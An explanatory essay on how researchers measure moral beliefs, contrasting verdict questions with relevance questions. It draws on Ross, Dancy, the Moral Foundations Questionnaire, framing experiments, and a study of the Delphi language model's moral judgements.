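# Asking what is right and asking what matters: combining judgement and relevance questions to map moral beliefs

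## What are the two questions, and what does each one record?

Researchers usually study people's beliefs about right and wrong by asking about them. Psychologists question volunteers, political scientists question voters, and computer scientists have begun to question language models. Most of the questions they ask are of two kinds. A *judgement question* asks for a moral evaluation, such as whether an act was wrong. A *relevance question* asks whether, or how much, some feature of a situation bears on right and wrong. The argument for asking both is that together they map someone's moral beliefs better than either does alone. To assess that argument, we need to know what each answer records, which depends a good deal on how the question is worded.

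Suppose Ruth has promised to meet a friend for coffee. On the way she comes across a stranger whose car has broken down on an empty road, and she stays to help, so her friend sits alone in the café for an hour. Was it wrong of her to break the promise?

Suppose someone answers "no". That answer is a *verdict*, an overall moral evaluation of a particular action, and it doesn't record the reasons behind it. The person may think a promise to have coffee is too small to have any moral force, or that it has real force but the stranger's trouble had more. People who hold these two views give the same verdict, but they would probably disagree about whether Ruth owes her friend an apology, and about what she should have done if the stranger had only wanted directions. Verdicts also depend on factual beliefs. Someone who assumes that another car would have come by in five minutes may answer "yes,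 wrong" while sharing every moral conviction of the person who answered "no". Kahane and Shackel (2010) make the general point in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* that many different sets of moral beliefs can lead to the same judgement, given suitable factual beliefs, and that one set of general moral beliefs can lead to opposite judgements about the same case.

The second question about Ruth is whether her promise counts against what she did. The promise is a *consideration*, a feature of the situation that may count for or against an action. If the person answers "yes", the researcher learns that the promise matters to them, and also learns its *direction*, which is whether it counts for or against the action. The researcher doesn't learn whether the person thinks Ruth acted wrongly, because the stranger's need may have counted for more. A "yes" alone also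 doesn't show the promise's *weight*, which is how much it contributes to the verdict compared with everything else.

### Ross on duties that can lose

Philosophers have long described this gap. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) discussed a case very like Ruth's, in which he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident, or help its victims, only by breaking the promise. He thought that breaking it was justified, and he wanted to explain why.

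G. E. Moore's explanation was that helping produces more good. Ross thought this was wrong about promises. In his example, keeping a promise would give the person it was made to 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would give somebody else 1,001. Moore's view would require breaking the promise. Ross doubted that anyone would accept this on reflection, and held that only a much bigger difference could justify breaking it. He thought Kant's view was no better, because it says the duty to keep promises never gives way to the duty to relieve distress, which rules out stopping for the accident.

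Ross distinguished what he called *prima facie* duties from duty proper. A person has a prima facie duty to do something because it is an act of one morally significant kind, such as keeping a promise, returning a favour or relieving distress. That would settle what the person ought to do if the act had no other morally significant features. Usually it has several, and what the person ought to do all things considered depends on all of them together. Ross compared this to gravity, in which a body tends to move towards each thing that attracts it, but its actual path depends on every force acting on it. Prima facie duties also differ in strength. Ross thought, for instance, that the duty not to harm people is more binding than the duty to do them good, which is why it is not generally acceptable to kill one person to keep another alive.

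Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie", because it suggests a first impression that might turn out to be mistaken, and he meant a real feature of the situation. Later writers, including Dabbagh in *Intuitions about moral relevance* (2021), often write *pro tanto* instead. A *pro tanto reason* counts for or against an action, but other reasons can outweigh it. Philosophers still disagree about whether Ross's duties are reasons of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) sets out four readings, on which a prima facie duty is a tendency to be right or wrong, a responsibility, a moral reason, or just a reason. The dispute matters little for survey design, because on all four readings an outweighed duty does not disappear. As Ross described it, someone who breaks a promise in order to relieve distress still recognises the duty to keep it, feels "not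 indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction", and should make it up to the other person somehow.

The judgement question about Ruth concerns what she ought to have done all things considered, and the relevance question concerns one pro tanto consideration. Ross thought people were entitled to much more confidence about the second than the first. He thought it as evident as an axiom of arithmetic that a promise creates a duty. But he considered a conclusion about what to do in a particular case only a probable opinion, more like a judgement of how beautiful a poem is on the whole.

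A "yes" to the relevance question is not evidence that someone thinks about promises the way Ross did. Ross held that a promise matters in itself, but a respondent who cares only about consequences can also agree that the promise counted against stopping, because stopping left a friend sitting in a café.

### What psychologists call a "judgement"

Psychologists also use the word "judgement" for a second kind of answer, which can cause confusion. The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, a widely used survey by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), has one part with relevance questions and another, usually called the judgement part, in which people say how far they agree with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" and "It can never be right to kill a human being". These answers record *statement agreement*, which is how far someone agrees with a general moral claim. They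 are not verdicts on an act, because the statements don't describe anything a particular person has done.

Van den Berg and Corrias (2023) argue in *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* that the questionnaire's developers intended the judgement half to capture judgements about specific contexts, but wrote general, abstract principles instead. The items seem to support this criticism. Some do not evaluate conduct at all ("I am proud of my country's history"). Another, "I would call some acts wrong on the grounds that they are unnatural", is a claim about relevance, even though it appears in the judgement half.

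*Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* (Paruzel-Czachura, Domurat and Nowak, 2023) provides a contrast. The 479 Polish women surveyed filled in the questionnaire and also read 21 short vignettes, rating the act in each from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". Those ratings are verdicts. In one vignette, a man forbids his wife to wear clothes that he has not approved. The researchers added the vignettes because abstract principles do not always predict what people do about a real case. They cite earlier work in which some people who declared themselves against abortion still decided to help a close friend or relative who was seeking one. Helping is not a verdict, and some of the helpers may have believed they were doing wrong, but a prediction based on their stated principle would have been mistaken.

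### Relevance in general and relevance in a case

Relevance questions also come in a general form and a particular one. The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* uses the general form. Respondents rate how relevant "whether or not someone suffered emotionally" is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, on a scale from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). The question describes no case, so respondents have to imagine one. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, worry that respondents may imagine different cases. Asked about a lack of respect for authority, one person may picture a child being rude to a parent and another a soldier disobeying a commanding officer. If the first answers 2 and the second 5, they may have different values, or they may just have thought of different cases.

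A general relevance rating also usually doesn't show whether a consideration counts for or against an act. A traditionalist could rate "whether or not someone conformed to the traditions of society" a 5 because they think breaking with tradition is bad. A radical could also give it a 5 because they think following tradition keeps old injustices going. The form doesn't record this difference. Researchers can easily guess which way some items count (few people think cruelty counts in an act's favour), but respondents haven't stated it.

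One solution is to measure direction separately. *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018) reports ratings of 2,941 photographs of morally good, bad and neutral content. Each photograph has a rating for moral wrongness and five more for its relevance to care, fairness, group loyalty, authority and purity. A picture of a nurse dressing a wound and a picture of a man inflicting one could both score high on relevance to care, but the wrongness rating would distinguish them.

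Another way is to ask about a specific case and state in the question whether a consideration counts for or against the act. Dabbagh describes experiments on the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway train from killing five people is to push a heavy bystander into its path. Participants said whether they agreed that the bystander's death "counts against Abigail pushing the bystander". In a companion case, where pressing a button sends the train down a track with one person on it, they said whether saving the five counted in favour of pressing it. With questions like these, all participants consider the same act, and agreement shows whether they think the consideration counts for or against it.

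This wording also has a weakness, which Dabbagh set out to examine. Some people may take "counts against pushing" to mean that pushing is wrong overall. A person who thinks Abigail should push would then reject the statement even if they thought the death mattered, and the researcher would mistake their overall verdict for a judgement about relevance.

### Wrong, but permissible

Researchers who want a verdict on a single act have asked whether it is wrong, permissible, appropriate or blameworthy, and whether the participant would do it. They have often treated the answers as interchangeable. Kahane and Shackel objected to this. "Appropriate" can mean either permitted or required, so somebody who calls Ruth's stop appropriate may or may not think she was free to drive on. People who answer "Would you do it?" are predicting their own behaviour. In one experiment that Kahane and Shackel cite,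 participants judged the act wrong in 69% of answers to dilemmas like the footbridge case, which suggests that they found it permissible in the other 31%. Participants said they would do it in only 8% of answers. The gap could be due to squeamishness or to the belief that the act is allowed but not required.

In *It's not right but it's permitted*, Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) tested the assumption directly with 660 participants and found that the different terms produced subtly different answers. For example, changing the legal status of the act affected answers under every wording, but it affected judgements of impermissibility most.

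*Within your rights* (Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, 2024) reports a sharper split in four experiments with 1,438 participants. The experiments used situations in which someone behaves badly but within their rights. Philosophers call such acts *suberogatory*, the opposite of acts that go beyond the call of duty. In one situation, an airline passenger refuses to change seats so that two newlyweds can sit together. In another, Jamie is the only known compatible donor for a cousin with kidney failure and does not offer a kidney. In a third, a man mows his lawn early on a Sunday, knowing that it will probably wake the neighbours. Participants used 100-point sliders to rate how good or bad each act was and, separately, how permissible it was. Some experiments replaced "good or bad" with "right or wrong", and the first had a version for each wording.

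| Experiment | Participants | Good/bad or right/wrong | Permissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 311 | −17.05 (bad) | +8.58 |
| 1b | 318 | −7.98 (wrong) | +13.0 |
| 2 | 316 | −16.12 (bad) | +14.33 |
| 3 | 237 | −8.27 (wrong) | +23.0 |

The figures are average ratings of the suberogatory acts, measured from the researchers' neutral point. The remaining 256 people took part in experiment 4, which showed the same pattern. Experiment 2 added cases with more at stake. In one, a woman wakes in hospital connected to a stranger who will most likely die if she unplugs herself, and she does. In another, a landowner refuses to share his well with a town in a drought. People rated these refusals as bad and blameworthy, but permissible.

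The last two experiments tested what predicts each answer. In experiment 3, participants also rated whether the person had a right to act as they did. Higher ratings for rights predicted higher ratings for permissibility (a regression coefficient of 4.21, controlling for other answers) but had no detectable relation to wrongness (−0.22, p = .73). Experiment 4 replaced the question about rights with one about character, which asked whether a good or a bad person would do this kind of thing. Character predicted wrongness (7.50) but did not detectably predict permissibility (1.48, p = .23). So the passenger is allowed to keep the seat because it is his, but keeping it is wrong because a selfish person would do that.

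The evidence for a split between "wrong" and "impermissible" has limits. The results are averages, so they don't show how many individuals rated an act both wrong and permissible. Two of the wrongness averages are only about eight points from neutral. No experiment asked about rights and character together, and the researchers measured these beliefs without manipulating them, so "predicted" means a statistical association. The split also depends on the case. Murray and colleagues found none in sacrificial dilemmas, where saving several people means sacrificing one, and they cite earlier studies in which "wrong" and "impermissible" drew nearly the same answers. Their explanation is that such dilemmas set one strict rule against another, so anyone who thinks the act breaks the more important rule will call it both wrong and impermissible.

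Where the split does occur, it makes the two kinds of answer harder to compare, because rights and character are themselves among the considerations that relevance questions cover. A respondent might say that the passenger's right to his seat matters a great deal. If the researcher then asks whether keeping the seat was wrong, the respondent may well say yes and look inconsistent. The same person would have called it permissible if asked, and that answer would have looked coherent.

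## Why might one question not be enough?

We can't infer a person's verdict on Ruth from their saying that her promise mattered, or infer from the verdict whether they think it mattered, so researchers have reason to ask both questions. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) make this point in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, their study of Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI trained to give moral judgements. They say that combining the two kinds of question in research on people arguably gives "a more complete picture of moral beliefs", and they credit the argument to *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011), a paper by Jesse Graham and colleagues on the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*. According to van den Berg and Corrias, the questionnaire's developers also say that they designed its judgement half to complement its relevance half.

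Fraser and colleagues give the conclusion without the reasoning, but simple arithmetic can fill in the steps. The people and numbers below are fictional, so they illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it.

### Ana, Ben and Cara

Suppose everyone who judges Ruth's case adds up the weights of the considerations in favour of stopping to help, then subtracts the weights of the considerations against. They say that what she did was fine if the total is above zero and wrong if it is below. With one consideration on each side, the verdict is the sign of *h* − *p*, where *h* is the weight of helping the stranger and *p* is the weight of the promise.

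| | Helping (*h*) | Promise (*p*) | Total | Verdict | Does the promise matter? | Total if helping counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | +2 | fine | yes | −0.5 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | +2 | fine | no | +1 |
| Cara | 3 | 5 | −2 | wrong | yes | −3.5 |

A researcher who asks only for verdicts will group Ana and Ben together. A finer scale wouldn't help, because both reach exactly +2. But only Ana thinks the promise matters, so their verdicts can differ when the case changes. If the stranger only wants directions, and helping therefore counts half as much, Ana thinks Ruth should have driven on, while Ben still thinks she was right to stop.

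A researcher who asks only what is relevant will group Ana and Cara together, since both say that the stranger's trouble and the promise matter. A researcher who also asks what Ruth should have done will find that Ana and Cara disagree, and can then tell all three people apart.

Two "yes" answers about relevance show that *h* and *p* are both above zero, but not which is larger. The verdict "fine" shows that *h* is greater than *p*, but *p* could still be zero. Together the answers show that *h* > *p* > 0, so both considerations count and the first counts for more.

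Asking both questions about one case still doesn't give the weights, so people who answer alike can differ a good deal. Dan, who gives helping 9 and the promise 3, would answer every question about Ruth's original case just as Ana does. But if the value of helping were halved, his total would be +1.5 and he would still approve of the stop.

Asking both questions can also fail to help if the answers are combined into one score. For each statement in one of their questionnaires, Fraser and colleagues wrote ten prompts for Delphi. Five tested whether the model would call a kind of act right or wrong, and five tested whether it would call the feature in question relevant to moral judgement. Each agreeing answer earned one point and each neutral answer half a point, which gave a single score out of ten. A score of five could therefore mean full marks for relevance and none for judgement, or the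 reverse. The total may be good enough for ranking broad themes, which was their aim, but it would not distinguish Ana from Ben.

### Could a researcher just collect more verdicts?

The case of the stranger who wants directions separated Ana from Ben without any question about relevance. Someone who thinks verdicts are enough can build on this by having the researcher make the stranger's trouble gradually less serious. Ana's verdict will switch when helping falls to 60% of its original weight, because 60% of 5 is 3. Ben's will not switch as long as helping counts for anything. From the switching point, the researcher can work out that the promise weighs three fifths as much as helping does for Ana, without her having to say so.

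Regression, a statistical method, can estimate how much each of many considerations contributes to people's verdicts. Some researchers try to learn about people's values from their verdicts. For example, Clearer Thinking's online tool Understanding Your Morality asks people to rate how immoral the actions in various scenarios are, then uses their ratings to analyze their "moral compass". Working from verdicts has an advantage over asking people what matters to them, because there is evidence that people misreport what influences them.

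One problem is the number of cases. Ten considerations that can each be present or absent make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different cases. If the weights simply add, a researcher doesn't have to present them all. There are only eleven unknowns, the ten weights and a starting point, so a modest set of well-chosen cases is enough, with some extra ones to allow for careless answers. But if each pair of considerations can also have a joint effect, the 45 pairs bring the total to 56 unknowns. If any combination might have its own effect, there are 1,024. So this method needs few cases only if moral considerations simply add, and several philosophers think they don't.

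Adding more cases also won't reveal whether a consideration matters if it never varies across them. If every vignette in a study involves a promise to a friend, the verdicts can't show whether promises to strangers count for less. Researchers can only vary features they have thought of. An open question about what matters in Ruth's case could bring up something the researchers hadn't thought of, but a relevance question with a fixed list of considerations would miss it, just as the vignettes would.

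Badly chosen cases can fail to reveal even the disagreement a researcher most wants to find. Delphi's developers reported that the model rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. As Fraser and colleagues point out, this ranking is little evidence of which principles the model had learned. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they produce, would agree with it. So would someone who thinks it is wrong to run over anybody, since killing four is worse than killing one. To tell them apart, the researcher has to ask whether running over one person to save four is acceptable.

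Regression could still recover the difference between Ana and Ben, and most of what else there is to know, if the researcher has a short list of considerations, varies them independently and has patient respondents. The case for adding a relevance question is stronger when the list is long or the researcher doesn't know what belongs on it.

### Could relevance ratings do the work alone?

Perhaps the researcher could drop the verdict question and ask only how much each consideration matters. Ana could rate helping 5 and the promise 3, Ben could rate them 2 and 0, and Cara 3 and 5. The researcher would then subtract one rating from the other to get each person's verdict.

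This works only if the researcher knows which ratings to subtract, and general relevance ratings usually don't record direction. It also assumes that people subtract. Someone else might give the same ratings as Ana but believe that a promise binds unless a life is at stake. For that person, the stranger's trouble would not excuse Ruth, and the verdict would be "wrong". The philosopher Jonathan Dancy writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that principles like Ross's specify what each feature contributes, one at a time, and "leave us to work out how these add up". Some philosophers rank the principles by importance and others leave the matter to judgement, and a list of ratings is compatible with either approach.

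Ratings can also mislead because respondents use the scale differently. Suppose two considerations favour an act and one opposes it, and a respondent rates them 1, 1 and 3. Subtracting the opposing rating from the sum of the favouring ones gives −1, which implies that the act is wrong. A second respondent has the same convictions but avoids the bottom of the scale, and answers 3, 3 and 5. The total is then +1, which implies that the act is fine. The researcher would infer a moral disagreement when the two respondents differ only in how they use the scale. Asking each of them for a verdict on the act would expose the mistake.

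Ratings may also fail to describe how the respondent makes judgements. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) treated the ratings as "self-theories", meaning people's own ideas about how they judge.

### What if the weights don't add, or don't stay the same?

Both of these shortcuts depend on something like the sum in the table. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, calls value *additive* when the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. Many ordinary things don't seem to work this way. A team of mediocre footballers who play well together may beat a team of brilliant individualists, and good ingredients can make a disgusting dish. G. E. Moore called such wholes "organic unities" and warned philosophers not to assume that the values of their parts add.

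Shelly Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) criticises a common way of arguing about right and wrong, which he calls the *contrast argument*. A philosopher compares the verdicts on two cases that are alike except for one factor, and takes a difference to show that the factor matters and no difference to show that it doesn't. To draw a general conclusion from one pair of cases, the philosopher has to assume that the factor makes the same contribution wherever it appears. Experiments with vignettes often make the same kind of comparison, so they have the same problem.

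Suppose that, for Ana, a promise's weight is 3 multiplied by how freely the person made it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A promise that Ruth's friend extracted with threats then has no weight. If a researcher compares a case with that promise to a case with no promise, Ana's verdict will be the same in both. The researcher could wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about promises, when she cares about them quite a lot.

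In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the additive view, though he admits that it seems unpopular in both ethics and economics. He begins with the ultimate bearers of value, the things someone desires for their own sake, such as freedom from pain. This suggests a reply to many apparent counterexamples. A knife and fork are worth more together than apart, but few people want cutlery for its own sake. They want to eat comfortably, and the value of that may simply add to the value of other goods. On this account, Ana gives weight to a *freely given* promise, not to promises in general, and that weight could be constant. But "promise" is then too crude an item for a questionnaire, and the researcher has to know how finely to describe each consideration before asking about it.

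Dancy's challenge is more radical, because he doubts that there has to be any fixed formula, additive or otherwise. He defends *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature which is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or may even be a reason against it. In his first example, something looks red to me, which is normally a reason to think it is red. But if I know that a drug has swapped red and blue in my vision, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue. It is then no reason at all to think it is red, rather than a reason that other evidence outweighs. Dancy thinks that reasons for action work this way too. The fact that an act is illegal often counts against doing it, but can count in favour for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life. He makes no exception for promises, and asks what we should say about a person who has promised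 not to keep their next three promises.

If Dancy is right, we can't write one number beside "promise" in Ana's row and use it everywhere, and we may not even be able to write a plus or a minus sign. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, uses adultery to explain what is at stake. A case of adultery may involve deceit, broken promises, pleasure, love and freedom. We might not know what to conclude about it, but we usually think we know whether each feature counts for or against the act, and Dancy questions this too.

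Generalists, who think that moral thought does depend on principles, have two main replies. One is to build the exceptions into the reason, so that what counts is a promise to do something that isn't immoral, made without duress, and so on. Dancy answers that this confuses two roles. The absence of duress is an *enabling condition*, which must hold for the promise to be a reason but is not itself a reason for Ruth to have coffee with her friend. This distinction matters to survey designers whatever they think of holism. If they ask whether it is relevant that nobody forced Ruth to promise, a sensible person may say "yes" and mean only that it lets the promise count. Respondents are less likely to mix up the two roles if they are asked what "counts against" stopping.

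Generalists can also claim that only a smaller set of reasons is constant. In Dancy's example, the fact that his son expects to see him in London is a reason to go only when it rests on something more basic, such as a promise. The basic reason might be constant even though the derived one applies only in some cases. Other generalists say that an act's being considerate or generous always counts in its favour. Dancy doubts this as well, saying that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate but that this doesn't give anyone a reason to do it.

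A survey measures what people believe, so a researcher doesn't have to settle this dispute about what reasons there are. Ana might give promises a constant weight even if she is wrong to. Whether people do this is an empirical question, and *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) runs a similar test on language models.

If people are holists in practice, however, the argument for asking two questions is weaker. General relevance ratings are most affected, since they require an answer that holds across cases. Verdict-only methods are also affected, because a regression weight becomes an average over whichever cases the researcher happened to choose. It still makes sense to ask about relevance and ask for a verdict in the same case, and Dancy himself recommends looking closely at the case in hand, but the answers are less informative about the next case. On his view, learning that a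 promise mattered in one case is a good reason to check whether a promise matters in another, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### What if the question changes which reasons people use?

Parents of small children know to ask "Do you want to brush your teeth first or put on your pyjamas first?" rather than "Do you want to brush your teeth?" Koralus and Alfano (2016), in *Reasons-based moral judgment and the erotetic theory*, use this example to introduce the idea that people make decisions by looking for answers to a particular question and tend to overlook reasons that don't answer it directly. ("Erotetic" means having to do with questions.) If they are right, a respondent's verdict may depend on how the researcher asks for it, even when the respondent's values haven't changed.

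The psychologist Eldar Shafir ran an experiment about a custody case. Parent A is average in most respects. Parent B has a higher income and a very close relationship with the child, but also travels a lot for work and has an extremely active social life. When Shafir asked one group which parent should get custody, 64% chose parent B. When he asked another group which parent should be denied custody, 55% also chose parent B. Since one parent has to get the child, these figures should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 119%. Parent B gives people more reasons than parent A does both to award custody and to deny it.

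Koralus and Alfano tried the same thing with a moral dilemma. Jane is hiding from soldiers with a group of townspeople when her baby starts to cry. She can keep her hand over the baby's mouth, which will smother it, or take her hand away, in which case the soldiers will find and kill everyone. The vignette listed several reasons under each option. Of the people who had to say which act was morally obligatory, 73.8% chose keeping the hand there, but of those who had to say which act was impermissible, only 53.2% chose taking it away. Jane has to do one or the other, so both answers commit people to the same act, yet the second was 20.6 percentage points less common. In a second experiment, they moved the emotional language from one option to the other. The gap shrank to 12.8 points but didn't disappear, which they took as evidence that emotive wording wasn't causing it.

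The third experiment matters most here because it tested what happens without the lists. It used six dilemmas and 1,541 participants, only some of whom saw reasons under each option.

| Dilemma | First option obligatory (reasons listed) | Second option impermissible (reasons listed) | Gap in points | Gap with no reasons listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pardoning an overly harsh sentence | 75.4% | 56.3% | 19.1* | 3.5 |
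| Cheating to save a friend from unfair expulsion | 14.9% | 37.2% | 22.3* | 1.2 |
| Sleeping with an official to get a spouse a transplant | 32.5% | 39.2% | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Crying baby | 61.7% | 52.4% | 9.3* | 7.9 |
| Hurting a child to stop a disruption | 70.2% | 56.3% | 13.9* | 1.7 |
| Accepting an unfair offer of money | 50.6% | 51.5% | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The asterisks mark statistically significant gaps. There were four when participants saw lists of reasons and none when they didn't. Koralus and Alfano conclude that the wording of the question produces the effect only when combined with reasons that answer one wording more directly than the other. "It would save the townspeople" directly answers "What is obligatory?" Using it to decide what is impermissible requires an extra step, which many people apparently don't take.

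This conclusion is more convincing for some dilemmas than for others. For the crying baby, the case they began with, the gap was 9.3 points with reasons and 7.9 without, so the lists may have had very little effect. The contrast is large for the pardon, the cheating friend and the disruptive child.

The finding complicates asking both questions, because a relevance question usually presents the respondent with a consideration, much as these lists did. If it comes first, it could change the verdict. Researchers can reduce the risk by asking for the verdict first, or by varying the order and checking whether it makes a difference. But going back to a single question would be an odd response. Someone who had asked only what was obligatory for Jane would have found a large majority for keeping her hand in place, and would not have known that the majority nearly disappeared when the question was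 worded differently.

A relevance question might help to explain the gap. On Koralus and Alfano's account, people understand all the reasons and give them the same relative weight under both wordings, but fail to use some of them. Alternatively, the wording might change the weights. Koralus and Alfano suggest that one could check this by interrupting people to ask how bad they find smothering the baby compared with failing to save the townspeople. They think it implausible that the answers would change with the wording, but they didn't run the test.

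### Mapping the links between ideas

Peter Levine thinks that questionnaires leave out how a person's moral ideas support one another, which he considers more important than either weights or verdicts. Ana's promise might matter to her because of what friends owe each other, or because she thinks society depends on people keeping their word. She would give the same two answers about Ruth either way, but her view of a promise to a company might depend on which reason she holds.

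In a small pilot project described in *an alternative to Moral Foundations Theory*, Levine asked 18 friends and colleagues to write down the principles they aspired to live by, the truths about life that bore on their important choices, and the methods they trusted for making moral decisions. He then showed each person their own answers as dots on a page and asked them to link related ideas and explain the links, adding new ideas if they wished. The maps averaged 20.7 ideas. Levine next put everyone's ideas on one plane and invited people to connect theirs to other people's, which had produced 1,283 links by the time he wrote.

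His participants also filled in the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, and he found no particular relationship between their scores and their maps. One woman, a liberal Catholic, scored 20 on purity, well above the average of 12.6 that he gives for politically moderate Americans. Yet she never mentioned purity while making her map, which centred on openness, friendship, love and just institutions. Another participant, a liberal atheist, scored 9 on purity. The two joined their maps through shared ideas about humility, deliberation and justice. Humility was one of the best-connected ideas in the whole network, but the questionnaire doesn't really cover it.

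Levine says that the sample was small and unrepresentative, and that knowing the participants probably influenced the results. It is hard to say which method described the Catholic woman's beliefs correctly. The questionnaire may have led her to endorse something that plays little part in her thinking. Or purity may matter to her only when a case brings it up, in which case an open question about her principles was unlikely to reveal it. The maps don't contain verdicts on particular cases, so we can't use them to decide between these explanations. Levine's main aim was to help people reflect on their ideas together and improve them, which is why he calls his method therapeutic. He leaves open whether the maps or the questionnaire would better predict what anyone does.

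## How did moral questionnaires come to ask both?

The purity scores in Levine's pilot project came from a questionnaire based on *moral foundations theory*, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. They searched lists of virtues from many cultures for widespread concerns that evolution could plausibly explain, and chose five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. According to the theory, people are born prepared to care about all five, and their culture and experience then develop some more than others. Most earlier moral psychologists had studied only justice, rights and welfare. Graham and colleagues thought this focus left out much of what matters morally to conservatives and to people in many non-Western cultures.

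Haidt writes that he used the theory to explain why a majority of Americans had preferred George W. Bush to John Kerry. He thought Democrats based their moral arguments on care and fairness, while Bush and other social conservatives appealed to all five foundations. The next year he began working with Jesse Graham and Brian Nosek on a questionnaire to measure how much people rely on each foundation. If liberals and conservatives differ over which considerations count morally, it makes sense to start by asking about relevance.

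### Fifteen considerations, and astrology

In the first study of their 2009 paper, Graham and colleagues asked 1,613 adults how relevant 15 considerations were when they decided whether something was right or wrong. Three considerations covered each moral foundation, such as whether someone used violence (care) or showed a lack of loyalty (loyalty). The researchers left out anything obviously linked to party politics, such as gun rights, so that people would be less likely to answer as they thought a liberal or a conservative should.

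The researchers included a sixteenth item, about whether someone believed in astrology, to catch people who weren't paying attention. They excluded the 65 participants (4%) who rated it in the upper half of the scale. These participants also gave higher and more uniform ratings to the other items, which suggests that they were choosing high numbers without reading much.

The more conservative the participants were, the less relevant they rated care and fairness, and the more relevant they rated loyalty, authority and purity. This held after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and income, and the pattern did not differ significantly between Americans, Britons and people from other countries. The political differences were a matter of degree, since people across the spectrum rated care and fairness as very relevant, and liberals on average did not dismiss the other three.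 If the researchers had asked only about care and fairness, liberals would have appeared to have more moral concerns than conservatives.

With three items per foundation, the scores were rough. Psychologists often check whether items belong together with *Cronbach's alpha*, a statistic that approaches 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. A common minimum is .70. Purity reached that minimum, but fairness scored .67, care .62, loyalty .59 and authority only .39. The three authority items don't obviously reflect a single attitude. They covered whether the people involved were of the same rank, whether someone neglected the duties of a role, and whether someone lacked respect for legitimate authority.

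### Why "self-theories"?

Graham and colleagues doubted that these ratings show how people make moral judgements. They cited a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson on the limits of introspection, and Haidt's own 2001 theory that moral judgements come from quick, automatic feelings, which people then use reasoning to justify. As van den Berg and Corrias explain, Haidt compared this reasoning to the work of a lawyer defending a conclusion already reached, rather than a scientist looking for one.

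Cara thinks that Ruth was wrong to break her promise. Perhaps she pictured the friend alone in the café, winced, and only then told herself that promises are very important. If a researcher asks how relevant promises are to her moral judgements, she will give a high number, but that number reflects her theory of how she judges, which could be false. Graham and colleagues therefore called relevance ratings "self-theories about moral judgment". They did expect the ratings to match the reasons people give in moral arguments, which would make them useful for understanding political debate even if they reveal little about how people reach their verdicts.

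The wording of the question also encourages this kind of answer. Participants rated how relevant each consideration was "to your thinking", which is partly a question about their own psychology. One item was whether a friend or relative had performed the action. Someone who knows that they judge their friends more leniently could truthfully call this relevant to their thinking while believing that it makes no difference to right and wrong. The argument for asking both questions depends on relevance answers expressing moral beliefs, but this person's answer reports a bias. Asking whether a consideration "counts against" an act, as in the footbridge experiments that Dabbagh describes, avoids the problem.

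### Twenty statements

For their second study, Graham and colleagues wanted items that were more concrete and so more likely to trigger moral intuitions. They wrote 20 statements for people to agree or disagree with, four for each foundation. Each set of four was meant to include a general ideal, a claim about government policy, a hypothetical scenario and a virtue. The scenario for care was "If I saw a mother slapping her child, I would be outraged". In the fairness scenario, a friend wants to cut into a long queue, and in the loyalty scenario, the police are looking for the participant's brother, who has committed a murder.

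The participants were 2,212 volunteers living in the United States, about half of them liberal. Not everyone received every part. About two thirds answered the relevance questions, which now had one or two extra items per foundation, and about two thirds rated the statements.

| Foundation | Alpha (relevance) | Alpha (statements) | Link to conservatism (relevance) | Link to conservatism (statements) |
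|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .71 | .50 | −.27 | −.32 |
| Fairness | .70 | .39 | −.36 | −.43 |
| Loyalty | .71 | .24 | +.11 | +.67 |
| Authority | .64 | .64 | +.39 | +.62 |
| Purity | .76 | .74 | +.38 | +.57 |

The last two columns show standardised regression coefficients, again controlling for age, gender, income and education. A negative coefficient means that more conservative people scored lower. The political pattern from the first study appeared in both sets of answers, and it was stronger in the answers to the statements for every foundation.

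Participants also took an *Implicit Association Test*, a sorting task that measures how strongly people associate themselves with liberals or conservatives. The result helped predict agreement with the statements for all five foundations, even after the researchers controlled for how people described their own politics. It improved predictions of the relevance ratings less, and did not detectably improve them for care and fairness. Graham and colleagues concluded that something beyond people's theories about themselves influences their moral judgements.

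That may be so, but the statements also differ from the relevance items in subject matter. The researchers had kept obvious politics out of the relevance items, yet one of the new fairness statements was "In the fight against terrorism, some people's rights will have to be violated", and a purity statement said that the government should help people avoid sin. Whether or not intuition is involved, any measure of political identity would probably predict answers to these statements better than it predicts ratings of "whether or not someone acted unfairly". Loyalty has the biggest gap between the two formats (.11 against .67), and one of its statements is about favouring one's own nation at the expense of others. The four loyalty statements also had very little in common (alpha = .24). Because the researchers changed both the form and the content of the questions, we can't tell how much of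 the difference is due to each.

Two more studies in the same paper give further reason to be careful about relying on one method. In one, visitors to a website said how much money they would need to do things like kick a dog in the head or renounce their citizenship. Conservatives demanded more for violations of loyalty, authority and purity, as the theory predicted. But once the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and religious attendance, conservatives also demanded very slightly more for violations of care and fairness. The researchers suggested that conservatives are more reluctant to trade away moral rules of any kind, and that their first two studies hadn't revealed this.

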